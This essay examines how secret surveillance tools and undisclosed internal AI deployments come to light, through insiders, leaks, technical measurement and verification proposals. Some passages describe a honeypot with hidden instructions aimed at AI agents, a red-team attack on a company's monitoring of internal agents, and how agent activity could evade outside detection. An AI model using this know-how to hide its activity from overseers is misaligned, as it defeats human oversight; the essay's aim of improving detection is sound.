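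Even if a request succeeds, the reply might come too late to reveal that a model exists. At the pace of Minnesota's reply, GPT-4 and o3 would both have been on sale before the documents arrived. A delay would matter less for a research model that the company never planned to sell, or for a question about how a company used a model before release.

Public bodies rarely have records of how AI companies use their own models internally. Police used the Stingray themselves, so their files recorded 47 uses in Erie County and 579 investigations in Milwaukee. The equivalent records for an internal AI model are on the company's servers. A government tester's file might show that an unreleased model could find serious software flaws in March, but not whether the company was using it to write training code in April.

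## Evidence from insiders and leaked files

Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T in San Francisco, had the company's wiring plans because he needed them for his job. Klein told Democracy Now! that in late 2002 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, came to his office to interview the one employee it would allow to work on a new installation nearby. The next year AT&T moved Klein to the building with the installation, 611 Folsom Street, and put him in charge of the internet room there.

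There Klein had to connect fibre-optic cables to a splitter, which divides a beam of light to send an identical copy of the traffic down a second cable. The copy went to room 641A, one floor below, which only staff with an NSA clearance could enter. Klein retired in 2004. Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026) reports that he walked into EFF's lobby in January 2006 and said he could prove that the NSA was tapping the internet's main cables. EFF sued AT&T later that month.

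The documents were clearly genuine, since AT&T asked the court to make EFF return them, but what they proved was less clear. A summary by EFF quotes its expert witness, the former FCC adviser J. Scott Marcus, as finding the equipment "well suited to the capture and analysis of large volumes of data". But neither Marcus nor Klein could see what the NSA kept. Klein's statement, reprinted in CorpWatch's *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, linked the room to the kind of data-mining the Pentagon had planned under its Total Information Awareness programme. The wiring plans couldn't confirm that link. In 2015 a federal judge in a later EFF case ruled that Klein could not establish from his own knowledge what the room was for.

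The Los Angeles Times also saw the documents but ran nothing, and its editor later said the paper could not work out what was going on. Wired published Klein's statement with excerpts from the documents on 22 May 2006. According to a court filing on Justia, the article appeared to include details of the secret room that were still blacked out in the public copy of Klein's court declaration. The exposure lag was about three years. Klein suffered fewer consequences than most whistleblowers because he had retired, so AT&T could not fire him, and the government never charged him.

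### Snowden and the phone records

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied many classified files and gave them to journalists. On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published the first, a secret court order issued that April requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Pell and Soghoian (2013) describe the programme behind the order in *A Lot More Than a Pen Register, and Less Than a Wiretap*. Since 2006 the NSA had collected records of nearly all domestic phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

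The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand "tangible things" relevant to an authorised investigation. It argued that the whole database was relevant because searching all of it was the only practical way to find the few records that mattered. Critics replied that a few relevant records do not make billions of others relevant. In December 2013, two federal judges disagreed about whether the programme was legal. An appeals court held in 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise it, and Congress ended it that year.

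USA Today had already reported in May 2006, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans. BellSouth and Verizon denied supplying them in bulk, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had taken part. The argument faded until the court order leaked in 2013. Nobody could deny the order in the same way, and within months the government had acknowledged the programme and published its legal reasoning. But the order alone did not show the programme's extent. Officials told the Washington Post in February 2014 that the NSA was by then getting less than 30% of Americans' call data, because it could not keep up with the growth of mobile phones.

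Some members of Congress had known all along. In 2009 a Justice Department official told a House subcommittee in public that Section 215 supported "an important, sensitive collection program" on which many members had been briefed. The transcript showed that a secret programme existed, but not what it collected. Senators Russ Feingold, Richard Durbin, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall gave equally vague warnings. Wyden told the Senate in 2011 that when Americans found out how the government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and Wyden, who knew that was wrong, did not tell the public.

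The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so the senators could probably have described the programme on the Senate floor without going to prison, but none of them did. The Senate could still have punished them, and they would have risked losing their access to secret briefings. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSA Surveillance and the Failure of Intelligence Oversight* (2013) reports that three weeks after the first story, Wyden, Udall and other senators wrote openly that the collection had "a significant impact on Americans' privacy".

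Snowden suffered far worse consequences than Klein. The government charged him with three felonies, two of them under the Espionage Act, and cancelled his passport. He has lived in Russia since 2013.

### A hacked vendor

Hacking Team, a company based in Milan, sold governments spyware that could take over a phone or computer. On 5 July 2015 an outside hacker using the name Phineas Fisher took control of the company's Twitter account and posted a link to about 400 gigabytes of its emails, invoices and source code.

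The leaked Hacking Team files showed that the FBI had been a customer since 2011, about four years before the leak. They also included a 2012 invoice to Sudan's intelligence service for €480,000. The company had told United Nations investigators only that it was not currently doing business in Sudan.

Anyone could check the material. The emails referred to the invoices, and Adobe had to fix previously unknown flaws in its Flash software that security researchers found among the files. Such material would have been very hard to forge. The files were much better evidence of what governments had bought than of whom they had spied on. Italian authorities investigated but never publicly identified the hacker. The company lost its general export licence the next year.

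### The list of ICE's tools

In July 2026 someone gave 404 Media a 12-page catalogue for investigators at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. 404 Media published it in *Leaked Document Shows the Surveillance Tech at ICE's Fingertips*. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* counts 115 systems in the catalogue, which briefly describes each one and explains how to request access. One of them, Locate X, lets an investigator draw a boundary around an area and find the mobile phones that were there. Another holds more than a billion airline travel records.

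The catalogue shows which tools investigators could ask to use, but not how often they used each one, against whom, or whether they needed a court's permission. It was two years old when it leaked, and it leaves out Mobile Fortify, an app officers have since used to scan people's faces in the street.

The source's identity is not public. ICE staff who leaked a different memo that August were worried about being caught. The memo announced that a company called ZeroFox would look for online information that could identify ICE employees, and one official said it sounded like "inside surveillance" (The Intercept, *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents*, 2026). Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic, told The Intercept that managers could use such a tool to find leakers by planting a piece of information and watching whether it reached a reporter.

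### A simple model of leaks

"Someone would have talked" is a common argument against the existence of a big secret. To quantify it, suppose N people know a secret and each discloses it at a constant yearly rate r, independently of the others. The chance that one person stays silent for t years is exp(−rt), so the chance that all N do, and the secret survives, is exp(−Nrt).

If 1,000 people know a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it per year, the secret has about a 90% chance of lasting one year and a 98% chance of lasting two months. The average wait for the first leak is ten years.

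Nobody has a good value for r, the chance per year that any one insider exposes the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from the number of people involved in three scandals and the years until each was exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated yearly leak rate per person |
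| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA's PRISM programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. The rate of 1 in 10,000 used above is about 24 times the lowest rate, but less than half the FBI figure.

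The estimates depend heavily on the headcounts. Grimes deliberately counted the entire staff of the NSA, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that only hundreds or even tens of people may have been involved in PRISM. If 300 people knew, the rate per person was a hundred times higher than Grimes estimated. His lowest rate therefore only makes sense when multiplied by an organisation's whole staff. Multiplying it by the few hundred people who know about a particular AI model would make the secret look much safer than it is.

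Grimes also made a mathematical error, which a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out three days after publication. When the number of people who knew changed over time, the model multiplied the current leak rate by all the years that had passed. As the conspirators died, the chance that the secret had already come out appeared to fall, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the rate over time instead:

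L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here L is the chance of exposure by year t and p is the yearly leak rate per person. The correction didn't affect the main results, which assumed a constant number of people.

The formula also oddly treats φ, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the number of leaks expected in a year. Since φ can't exceed one, under the model a secret that everyone on Earth knew would have a 37% chance of surviving for a year. Grimes kept this expression in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. For a secret known to a thousand people, though, the two models nearly agree.

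The more serious objections are about the evidence. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three cases are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. This makes the estimated rates too high, while counting everyone on the staff makes them too low, and there is no way to tell which error is bigger. People also differ in how readily they disclose secrets. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a secret is likely to come out if people lose little and gain a lot by defecting. Wyden and Snowden both knew about the phone records and objected, but only Snowden disclosed the programme.

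### Leaks that exposed nothing

Grimes assumes that any leak exposes the secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a counterexample. Its security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information from September 1943, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most seem to have been accidental. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, so there were roughly six leaks per thousand people per year over two years. If any one leak had exposed the project, the secret would have lasted about half a day, but the American public learned of the bomb only in August 1945, when President Truman announced it.

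A better model therefore needs another factor, q, the chance that a given leak becomes solid public evidence. The chance that the secret survives is then exp(−Nrqt). In the Manhattan Project, q was tiny. Most workers did not know what they were building, newspapers cooperated with wartime censorship, and Soviet spies who learned the secret did not want to publish it. For an AI company, q must be much higher, since reporters are looking for such stories. But a leak there can also stay hidden from the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and stole details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff about the breach that April, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

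The wartime cases also show that seemingly separate leaks can share a source. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the American South preached sermons about the devastating energy in uranium-235. The sermons seemed unrelated until investigators traced them all to one pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. People can also keep silent for the same reason. The project's official history attributes its secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the troops, which most of the workers shared.

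Shared motives make a secret more likely to last than in the simple model, which assumes that people act independently. Suppose it is equally likely that nobody at a company is unhappy enough to talk or that everyone has a 2 in 10,000 chance of talking each year. The average yearly chance is still 1 in 10,000, but 1,000 people would have a 57% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, compared with 37% in the simple model. Shared motives also mean that once people start talking, many may do so at about the same time.

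### What AI company staff may disclose

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, much as FBI agreements forbade police to admit they had bought a Stingray. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Within a week, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

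That freed people to criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret, almost certainly including any unannounced model. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report lawbreaking, were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

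California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. The law (text on FindLaw) bars AI developers from punishing "covered" employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract to stop them from reporting one. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about a report.

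Using a powerful model without disclosing it is not in itself illegal, nor is it in itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk must also involve certain weapons, crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee, covered or not, may also report a breach of SB 53 itself to the government. An employee who reported an undisclosed model would therefore have a much stronger claim to protection if the company had lied about the model's risks or left it out of a report the law required.

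The law does not protect employees who tell a journalist. The attorney general might investigate a covered employee's report, but the public may never hear about the report because it is exempt from records requests. Contractors have no protection. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists them among the groups lawmakers removed from the bill. LawAI notes, however, that AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

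Kwon and Casper point out that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. But the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors, and it also covers people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. In that respect it is broader than California's.

A federal bill would extend similar protection to AI workers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and it went to a committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792* records no further action by June 2026. The bill would protect workers who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and would give those who suffered retaliation their jobs back with double the lost pay. Twenty-two groups endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows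 for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors added, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

Retaliation is hard to prove, even when the law protects employees who speak up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

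### What staff can show without documents

Some staff talk to reporters anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen anonymous sources described the companies' internal debates to Mills. Many employees no longer believed the models could be safely released, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

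An independent leak rate of 1 in 10,000 people a year does not explain that many sources. Even if 10,000 people at the two companies knew about the models, that rate would give an average of one disclosure a year. The sources evidently shared a worry, and one source often leads a reporter to another. People are also far more willing to describe a problem anonymously than to hand over a file.

The companies' replies support part of the story. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company disputed in its reply that such models exist, and there was already outside evidence of them, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

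But the report is much weaker evidence of any particular deployment. It doesn't establish when either company began using a given model, what work the model did or what access it had. Without a start date, nobody can work out how long the use went on before it was exposed. Two dozen sources also can't establish how common the fear is among thousands of employees.

In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning about a project called Q*. Reuters had not seen the letter. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the report an "unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project was real. Outsiders still argued for months about what it could do. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and OpenAI released o1, the first model to come out of it, in September 2024.

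An employee without documents can therefore often establish that a model exists, especially if the company doesn't deny it. Proving what the model can do, or that the company is using it, is harder and would probably take a dated internal record, such as an access log or a memo announcing the model to staff. A single memo or screenshot is now very easy to fake with AI, so reporters would want many records that fit together, as Hacking Team's leaked files did, or a company reaction like AT&T's.

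Taking such records is risky. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for passing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover giving them to the press, or reporting a model whose use is legal. The safest useful thing an employee can disclose is probably a model's internal name. Daniel Rigmaiden got much further once he had found the word "stingray", and an investigator with subpoena power could use a model's name to demand the records that the employee thought too risky to take.

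### If fewer people have access

A company can make leaks less likely by telling fewer people. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year, cutting the group from 1,000 people to 50 raises the chance that the secret lasts the year from 90% to 99.5%. Each person's chance of leaking would probably fall too, because managers would choose people they trusted, and each person would know there were only 49 other suspects. Forno's trick of planting information also works better on a small group, since the company can give each person a slightly different version.

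More people usually know about a restricted model than have access to it, because somebody has to allocate the computing power, watch the logs and answer the board's questions. Restricting a model also limits what the company gains from it, since it can't raise the productivity of thousands of staff if only 50 of them may use it.

That trade-off could weaken as AI agents do more of the research. A few dozen people might then be able to direct a model that does the work of a large department. The company would get most of the benefit, while very few employees would know enough to report it.

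## Evidence from technical measurement

Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret tool without an insider's help, because many tools have to transmit signals or contact other computers to work. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received a text message with a link. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, opened the link on their own phone and captured a copy of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus can copy a phone's messages and passwords and switch on its camera and microphone. Citizen Lab's *Hide and Seek* (2018) explains how the group used that copy to look for other copies.

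### From one phone to 45 countries

The spyware exchanged data with servers that relayed its operator's commands. Anyone else who visited such a server got a harmless-looking decoy page. The decoy was part of NSO's own software and probably existed nowhere else, so Citizen Lab scanned the internet for it and found 237 servers. NSO apparently took these down before Citizen Lab published its findings, and later removed the decoys. Citizen Lab then found other ways to recognise the servers, partly from how they set up encrypted connections. By August 2018 it had found 1,091 internet addresses and sorted most of them into 36 groups, each apparently run by a different customer.

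Citizen Lab next looked for infected phones. Before contacting a server, a phone looks up its address in the internet provider's directory, which stores the address briefly in case another customer needs it. Using about 38,000 relays around the world, Citizen Lab checked whether providers' directories already held the addresses of Pegasus servers. If one did, a customer of that provider had probably just looked the server up, and an infected phone was a likely reason.

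This method can produce false hits, for example if the researchers' own query puts the address into the directory. The researchers tested the method for 24 hours on random addresses that nobody else should have looked up, and tightened their rules until no false hits remained. They counted a suspected infection only when customers of the same provider had looked up both of an operator's main command servers. They found suspected infections in 45 countries, linked to 33 of the 36 groups. Some of the countries may be wrong, because a phone that uses a satellite link or a virtual private network can appear to be somewhere else. The researchers didn't know what share of lookups they could see, so they may have missed many infections.

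The scans were better at detecting Pegasus than at identifying who was using it. NSO objected that it did not operate in many of the countries listed, and Citizen Lab replied that the list showed where infected phones seemed to be, not necessarily where the customers were. The researchers linked one operator, which they called KINGDOM, to Saudi Arabia. It had suspected infections in 12 countries, including Canada and the United Kingdom, and its targets included a Saudi activist living abroad. This is good circumstantial evidence, but scans can't provide direct records of sales, such as the invoices in Hacking Team's leaked files.

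Examining a phone directly gives stronger evidence about one victim. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* describes how Amnesty refined its methods after someone targeted one of its staff in 2018, and lists 700 web addresses connected with Pegasus. Investigators can search a phone's records for contact with such addresses and for traces of the spyware. In July 2021 the Washington Post reported Amnesty's results for 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list of possible targets. Amnesty found signs of infection on 23 phones and of an attempt on 14. Results for the other 30 were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had replaced the phone. Android phones keep fewer of the records that investigators need, so finding no traces on one is weaker evidence that it wasn't infected.

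### Listening for fake phone masts

Radio surveys for cell-site simulators have produced less certain results. *SeaGlass* (Ney, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey that put $502 sensors in 15 ridesharing cars in Seattle and Milwaukee. The sensors recorded the cell masts within range for about two months in each city. The researchers then looked for masts that seemed to move, appeared only briefly or used unusual settings.

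The University of Washington's *Catching the IMSI-catchers* (2017) flagged 13 of 1,137 masts in Seattle because sensors had picked up their signals in places that didn't fit a model of how signals fade with distance. Six were clearly false alarms. The researchers doubted that the other seven were cell-site simulators, since other tests found nothing odd about them. Two other anomalies were harder to dismiss. A mast near an immigration office south of Seattle broadcast on six channels in two months, while 96% of masts used only one. Another, near the airport, once broadcast with four settings that no other mast used. But the team could not confirm a simulator without more evidence, such as police records.

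Ney and colleagues estimated what the model might miss by adding one fake reading to the data for each of 100 real masts, as if a simulator had copied that mast's identity. When the fake signals were strong and 4 km from the real masts, the model flagged 66 masts, 53 of them correctly. About a fifth of the alarms were false, and the model missed 47 of the 100 fakes. It detected no fakes within 1 km of the real mast.

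Milwaukee was in some ways a better test, because records released under a public-records request had shown that police there used a simulator about ten times a month from 2011 to 2015. At that rate, they would have used it about 20 times during the survey, but the researchers report no convincing sign of it. Their sensors monitored mainly 2G signals, and six cars cannot cover a whole city, so finding nothing is weak evidence that police have stopped using the device.

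Every cell-site simulator has to make phones reveal their permanent numbers. Marlin, a detector built by Tucker and colleagues, measures the share of connections that contain a message with this effect. In more than 400 hours of ordinary traffic, some of it at football games, the median was below 3%. During two hours in a coffee shop opposite a courthouse where a prominent public figure was appearing, it was about 29%. When the researchers returned on a quiet day, it was 1.3%. The suspected simulator had copied the identity of a genuine mast, so many older detectors would have missed it.

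The difference was far too large to be due to chance, but a statistical test can't establish its cause. The researchers explained why they thought an overloaded network and a deliberate attempt to block phones were both unlikely causes. They reported their findings to national law enforcement, who thanked them but did not confirm anything.

Rayhunter, EFF's free software for a cheap mobile hotspot, lets amateurs search for simulators too. It warns the user when a mast requests the permanent number in suspicious circumstances or tries to push the device onto 2G. In September 2025 EFF reported that Rayhunter had caught every attack by a commercial simulator in a test. Users had taken it to dozens of American protests and found no evidence of a simulator, although recordings made in Chicago and New York, away from protests, probably did show one. EFF's *Rayhunter* (2026), revised in April, still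 reports no evidence of simulators at US protests.

Straight Arrow News got a different result with Marlin, finding signs of a simulator near the immigration building in Portland, Oregon, where people had been protesting (OPB, 2025). Latin Times' *‘Grave Concerns’ of Efforts to ‘Track’ Anti-ICE Protesters Spread After* describes a similar finding at a 4 July protest in Tukwila, Washington. The results may differ because EFF's users were not at either place. Marlin also picks up messages that a mast sends to other people's phones, while Rayhunter monitors only the traffic to its own hotspot.

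None of these surveys identified an operator, but warrants can. In a 2026 case, federal investigators obtained warrants to use simulators to locate a producer who worked for the journalist Don Lemon, according to Raw Story's *‘Appalling’* (2026). The warrants linked the simulators to federal agents and a specific target, although a warrant alone does not prove that the agents used them.

### Aircraft that fly in circles

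Many aircraft broadcast a code that identifies the plane, and hobbyists' receivers pick it up. Columbia Journalism Review's *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* explains how reporters used these signals in 2017. They trained a machine-learning program on the flight records of about 100 planes known to belong to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and of 500 others chosen at random. The program then searched almost 20,000 planes for ones that flew like the government planes.

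BuzzFeed's program picked out about 69 planes, according to R-bloggers' *Buzzfeed trains an AI to find spy planes*, and several were false alarms. BuzzFeed's article, quoted in *At the intersection of machine learning & journalism* (2017), says some belonged to skydiving businesses, whose planes also circle over a small area. The list was still short enough for reporters to check by hand. If the program had wrongly flagged even 1% of the planes it screened, they would have had about 200 false leads.

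The program could find only planes that appeared in the data and flew like the planes it was trained on. BuzzFeed News had reported earlier that about two dozen FBI planes and more than 130 planes registered to Homeland Security never appeared on the tracking website.

Identifying a plane's real operator took more work, because the FBI registers its aircraft to fictitious companies. The reporters found that one plane belonged to the US Marshals, who had used it to hunt drug cartel leaders in Mexico. They had less success with a plane that carried a surveillance camera and regularly circled around Palm Beach, Florida. The county sheriff had reserved other registration numbers in the same format, but the sheriff's office would not confirm or deny that the plane was its own, Columbia Journalism Review reports. It also refused a request for documents.

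### What service providers see

A company whose service carries an attack may have records of the attacker's accounts as well as the victims'. In May 2019 WhatsApp found that someone was using its call feature to install spyware, even on the phones of people who didn't answer. It fixed the flaw and identified about 1,400 targets. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, later wrote that the attackers had used servers previously associated with NSO, and that WhatsApp had traced some of the accounts to NSO. WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019.

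The lawsuit revealed much that the logs had not. NSO's evidence showed that it had been installing Pegasus through WhatsApp since at least April 2018, so the exposure lag was at least a year. It also showed that NSO continued for months after WhatsApp sued. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. NSO had long refused to name its customers, but at a hearing in April 2025 its lawyer named Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as governments behind the 2019 attacks.

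In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users that they had been targets of spyware made by Paragon, another company founded in Israel. The warnings named Paragon but did not identify the government responsible. An Italian parliamentary committee later found that Italy's intelligence services had used the spyware on two activists who had received warnings. The committee found no evidence that the services had targeted the journalist Francesco Cancellato, who had also received a warning, and it did not identify who had.

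AI companies can monitor their customers in a similar way. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran had used its Claude models for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. In Mali, a single consultant had used Claude to build a system that took data from mobile phone companies and compiled dossiers on people. In China, one office that monitors religious affairs and its AI assistant had replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic also found a commercial surveillance platform, not yet in operation, aimed at people in Iran and the Persian Gulf.

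These logs can reveal more than WhatsApp's because customers tell the model what they want done. But outsiders can't read the conversations, so they largely have to trust Anthropic about who was behind each account. The company banned the accounts, and Axios reports that Mali's government then ran its system locally with other models. Anthropic could no longer observe it after that. An AI company that runs its own model on its own computers also has no outside provider that might notice what it is doing.

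### What an internal AI model gives off

Running a large model takes a lot of electricity, which outsiders can sometimes measure. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air with a thermal camera. The city's mayor had said that only 15 of the site's 35 gas turbines were running, but the pictures showed that at least 33 were hot. This was strong evidence that those turbines were running, but the pictures could not show what the computers were doing.

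Changes in power use might give a clue to what a company's chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, so power use can swing sharply within seconds. Customer demand tends to follow the working day instead. But companies have reasons to smooth out the swings, because they can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Reinforcement learning also makes the pattern harder to read, since the model spends much of its training writing answers, as it does for customers. Internal agents do the same kind of work and can run all night.

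Satellite images show how fast a company is expanding. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a data centre's power capacity partly by examining the cooling equipment in such images. A company can't easily hide a new building, but it can change what runs inside without altering anything visible from above. Chip sales help to estimate how much computing power a company owns, but not how it uses that power, because the same chips can switch between training models and serving customers.

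Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest that outsiders could not spot a secret model by looking for computing power that a company's products don't account for. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and about $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the research money went on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. Such a large research budget is normal for a frontier company, so it is not evidence of an undisclosed model.

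Some AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, which have more detailed records. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented, how busy they are and how much data they exchange. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argued that providers could use such information to help regulators, and might be able to distinguish training from ordinary use. Providers would find it much harder to distinguish an employee's request from a paying customer's, since both can go to the same model on the same chip. The AI company's own account records would show the difference. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider has records of that use.

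Text or code that reaches the public can reveal more about a model than any of these physical traces. In April 2024, users of a website for comparing chatbots noticed an unusually capable model called "gpt2-chatbot". It was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced the next month. OpenAI had put the model on the site for testing, so users discovered an unreleased model but learned nothing about work inside the company.

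The contest entry on GitHub, and perhaps the messages on the German wiki, were closer to that, since OpenAI had not meant either to appear. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has searched for AI agents more systematically. It set up deliberately vulnerable servers containing hidden instructions that a language model would probably follow and ordinary hacking software would ignore. In an early trial, it recorded about eight million break-in attempts, eight of which appeared to come from AI agents. It could not tell which company's staff, if any, had run them.

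### How easily 50,000 agents could disappear

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff and each runs ten agents, which each write 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Together they write:

5,000 × 10 × 50 = 2.5 million tokens a second

The agents' output would be about 6.5 trillion tokens a month. In October 2025 Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its services, so the agents' output would be about 0.5% of that. OpenAI said the same month that it was handling 6 billion tokens a minute for developers who build its models into their own software, and the agents' share of that would be 2.5%. Both totals have probably grown a great deal since.

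These percentages may be too low, because Google's total probably includes what its models read as well as what they write. Agents read a lot, including code, documents and their own earlier work. If they read 20 tokens for every one they wrote, their share of Google's total would be about 10%. An outsider would still have no figure to compare that share with, since a company's published total does not separate out its own staff's traffic.

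The agents' electricity use would also be hard to notice. Suppose each chip generates 500 tokens a second, shared among several agents, and needs 2 kilowatts including cooling. The agents would then need 5,000 chips and 10 megawatts, or 1% of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre. An outside estimate of that site's power use with a 10% error could be off by 100 megawatts, ten times what the agents use. A larger model might generate far fewer tokens per chip, but even five times the power would be within that error.

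### Checking from inside

Someone with access to the company's records could count the tokens directly. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose what proportion of their internal inference (running models, as opposed to training them) goes to internally deployed models. Companies could measure inference in calculations, chip-hours or tokens, and would report the average for the previous month. A rising share might show that a company was having these models do more of its own research.

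The proposed figure covers only inference inside the company, so if internal use grew tenfold but was split between models as before, the reported proportion would not change. Reporting internal inference as a share of all the company's computing would be more informative, but it would also reveal more to competitors. Charnock and colleagues do not include their proposed figure among the four disclosures they consider most urgent. They also concede that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside could check its reports.

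Companies have tried some outside checking, though not of this figure. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. These exercises show that outsiders can examine an internal model that a company shows them, but not that they could find one the company left out.

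Researchers have tested technical methods that could help check a company's records. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud showed how a company could prove what data it had used to train a model. The company saves copies of the model during training, and an inspector repeats selected parts of the training to see whether the results match the saved copies. Their experiments used models around the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

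Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a similar method for inference. An inspector reruns a request with the same model and the same random numbers, which should produce nearly the same text. In their tests, 300 tokens were almost always enough to detect that a more compressed version had replaced the model. An inspector could use this method to check a company's claim that certain chips had been running a public model. The inspector would need a copy of the model and a fair sample of the chips' actual output.

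Methods for getting a fair sample are still mostly proposals. In 2023 Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check it later. Baker and colleagues (2025) describe several other safeguards that they think still need a good deal of research and development, including security features built into chips and separate devices that monitor the chips. Nobody has shown that such a system works across a frontier company's data centres when the company is determined to cheat.

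It would also have to cover nearly all of a company's chips. If inspectors confirmed what 95% of a company's 500,000 chips were doing, the remaining 25,000 could still run the 50,000 agents in the example five times over.

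## Evidence from official inquiries and compulsory reports

A defendant or a records requester could find out about one police force's cell-site simulators, but only a body with authority over many agencies could make them all count their devices. The House Oversight Committee, which can subpoena witnesses and documents, began asking about the devices in April 2015. Its *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016) listed 434 of them, 310 at the Justice Department and 124 at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The two departments had spent more than $95 million on the technology in fiscal years 2010 to 2014.

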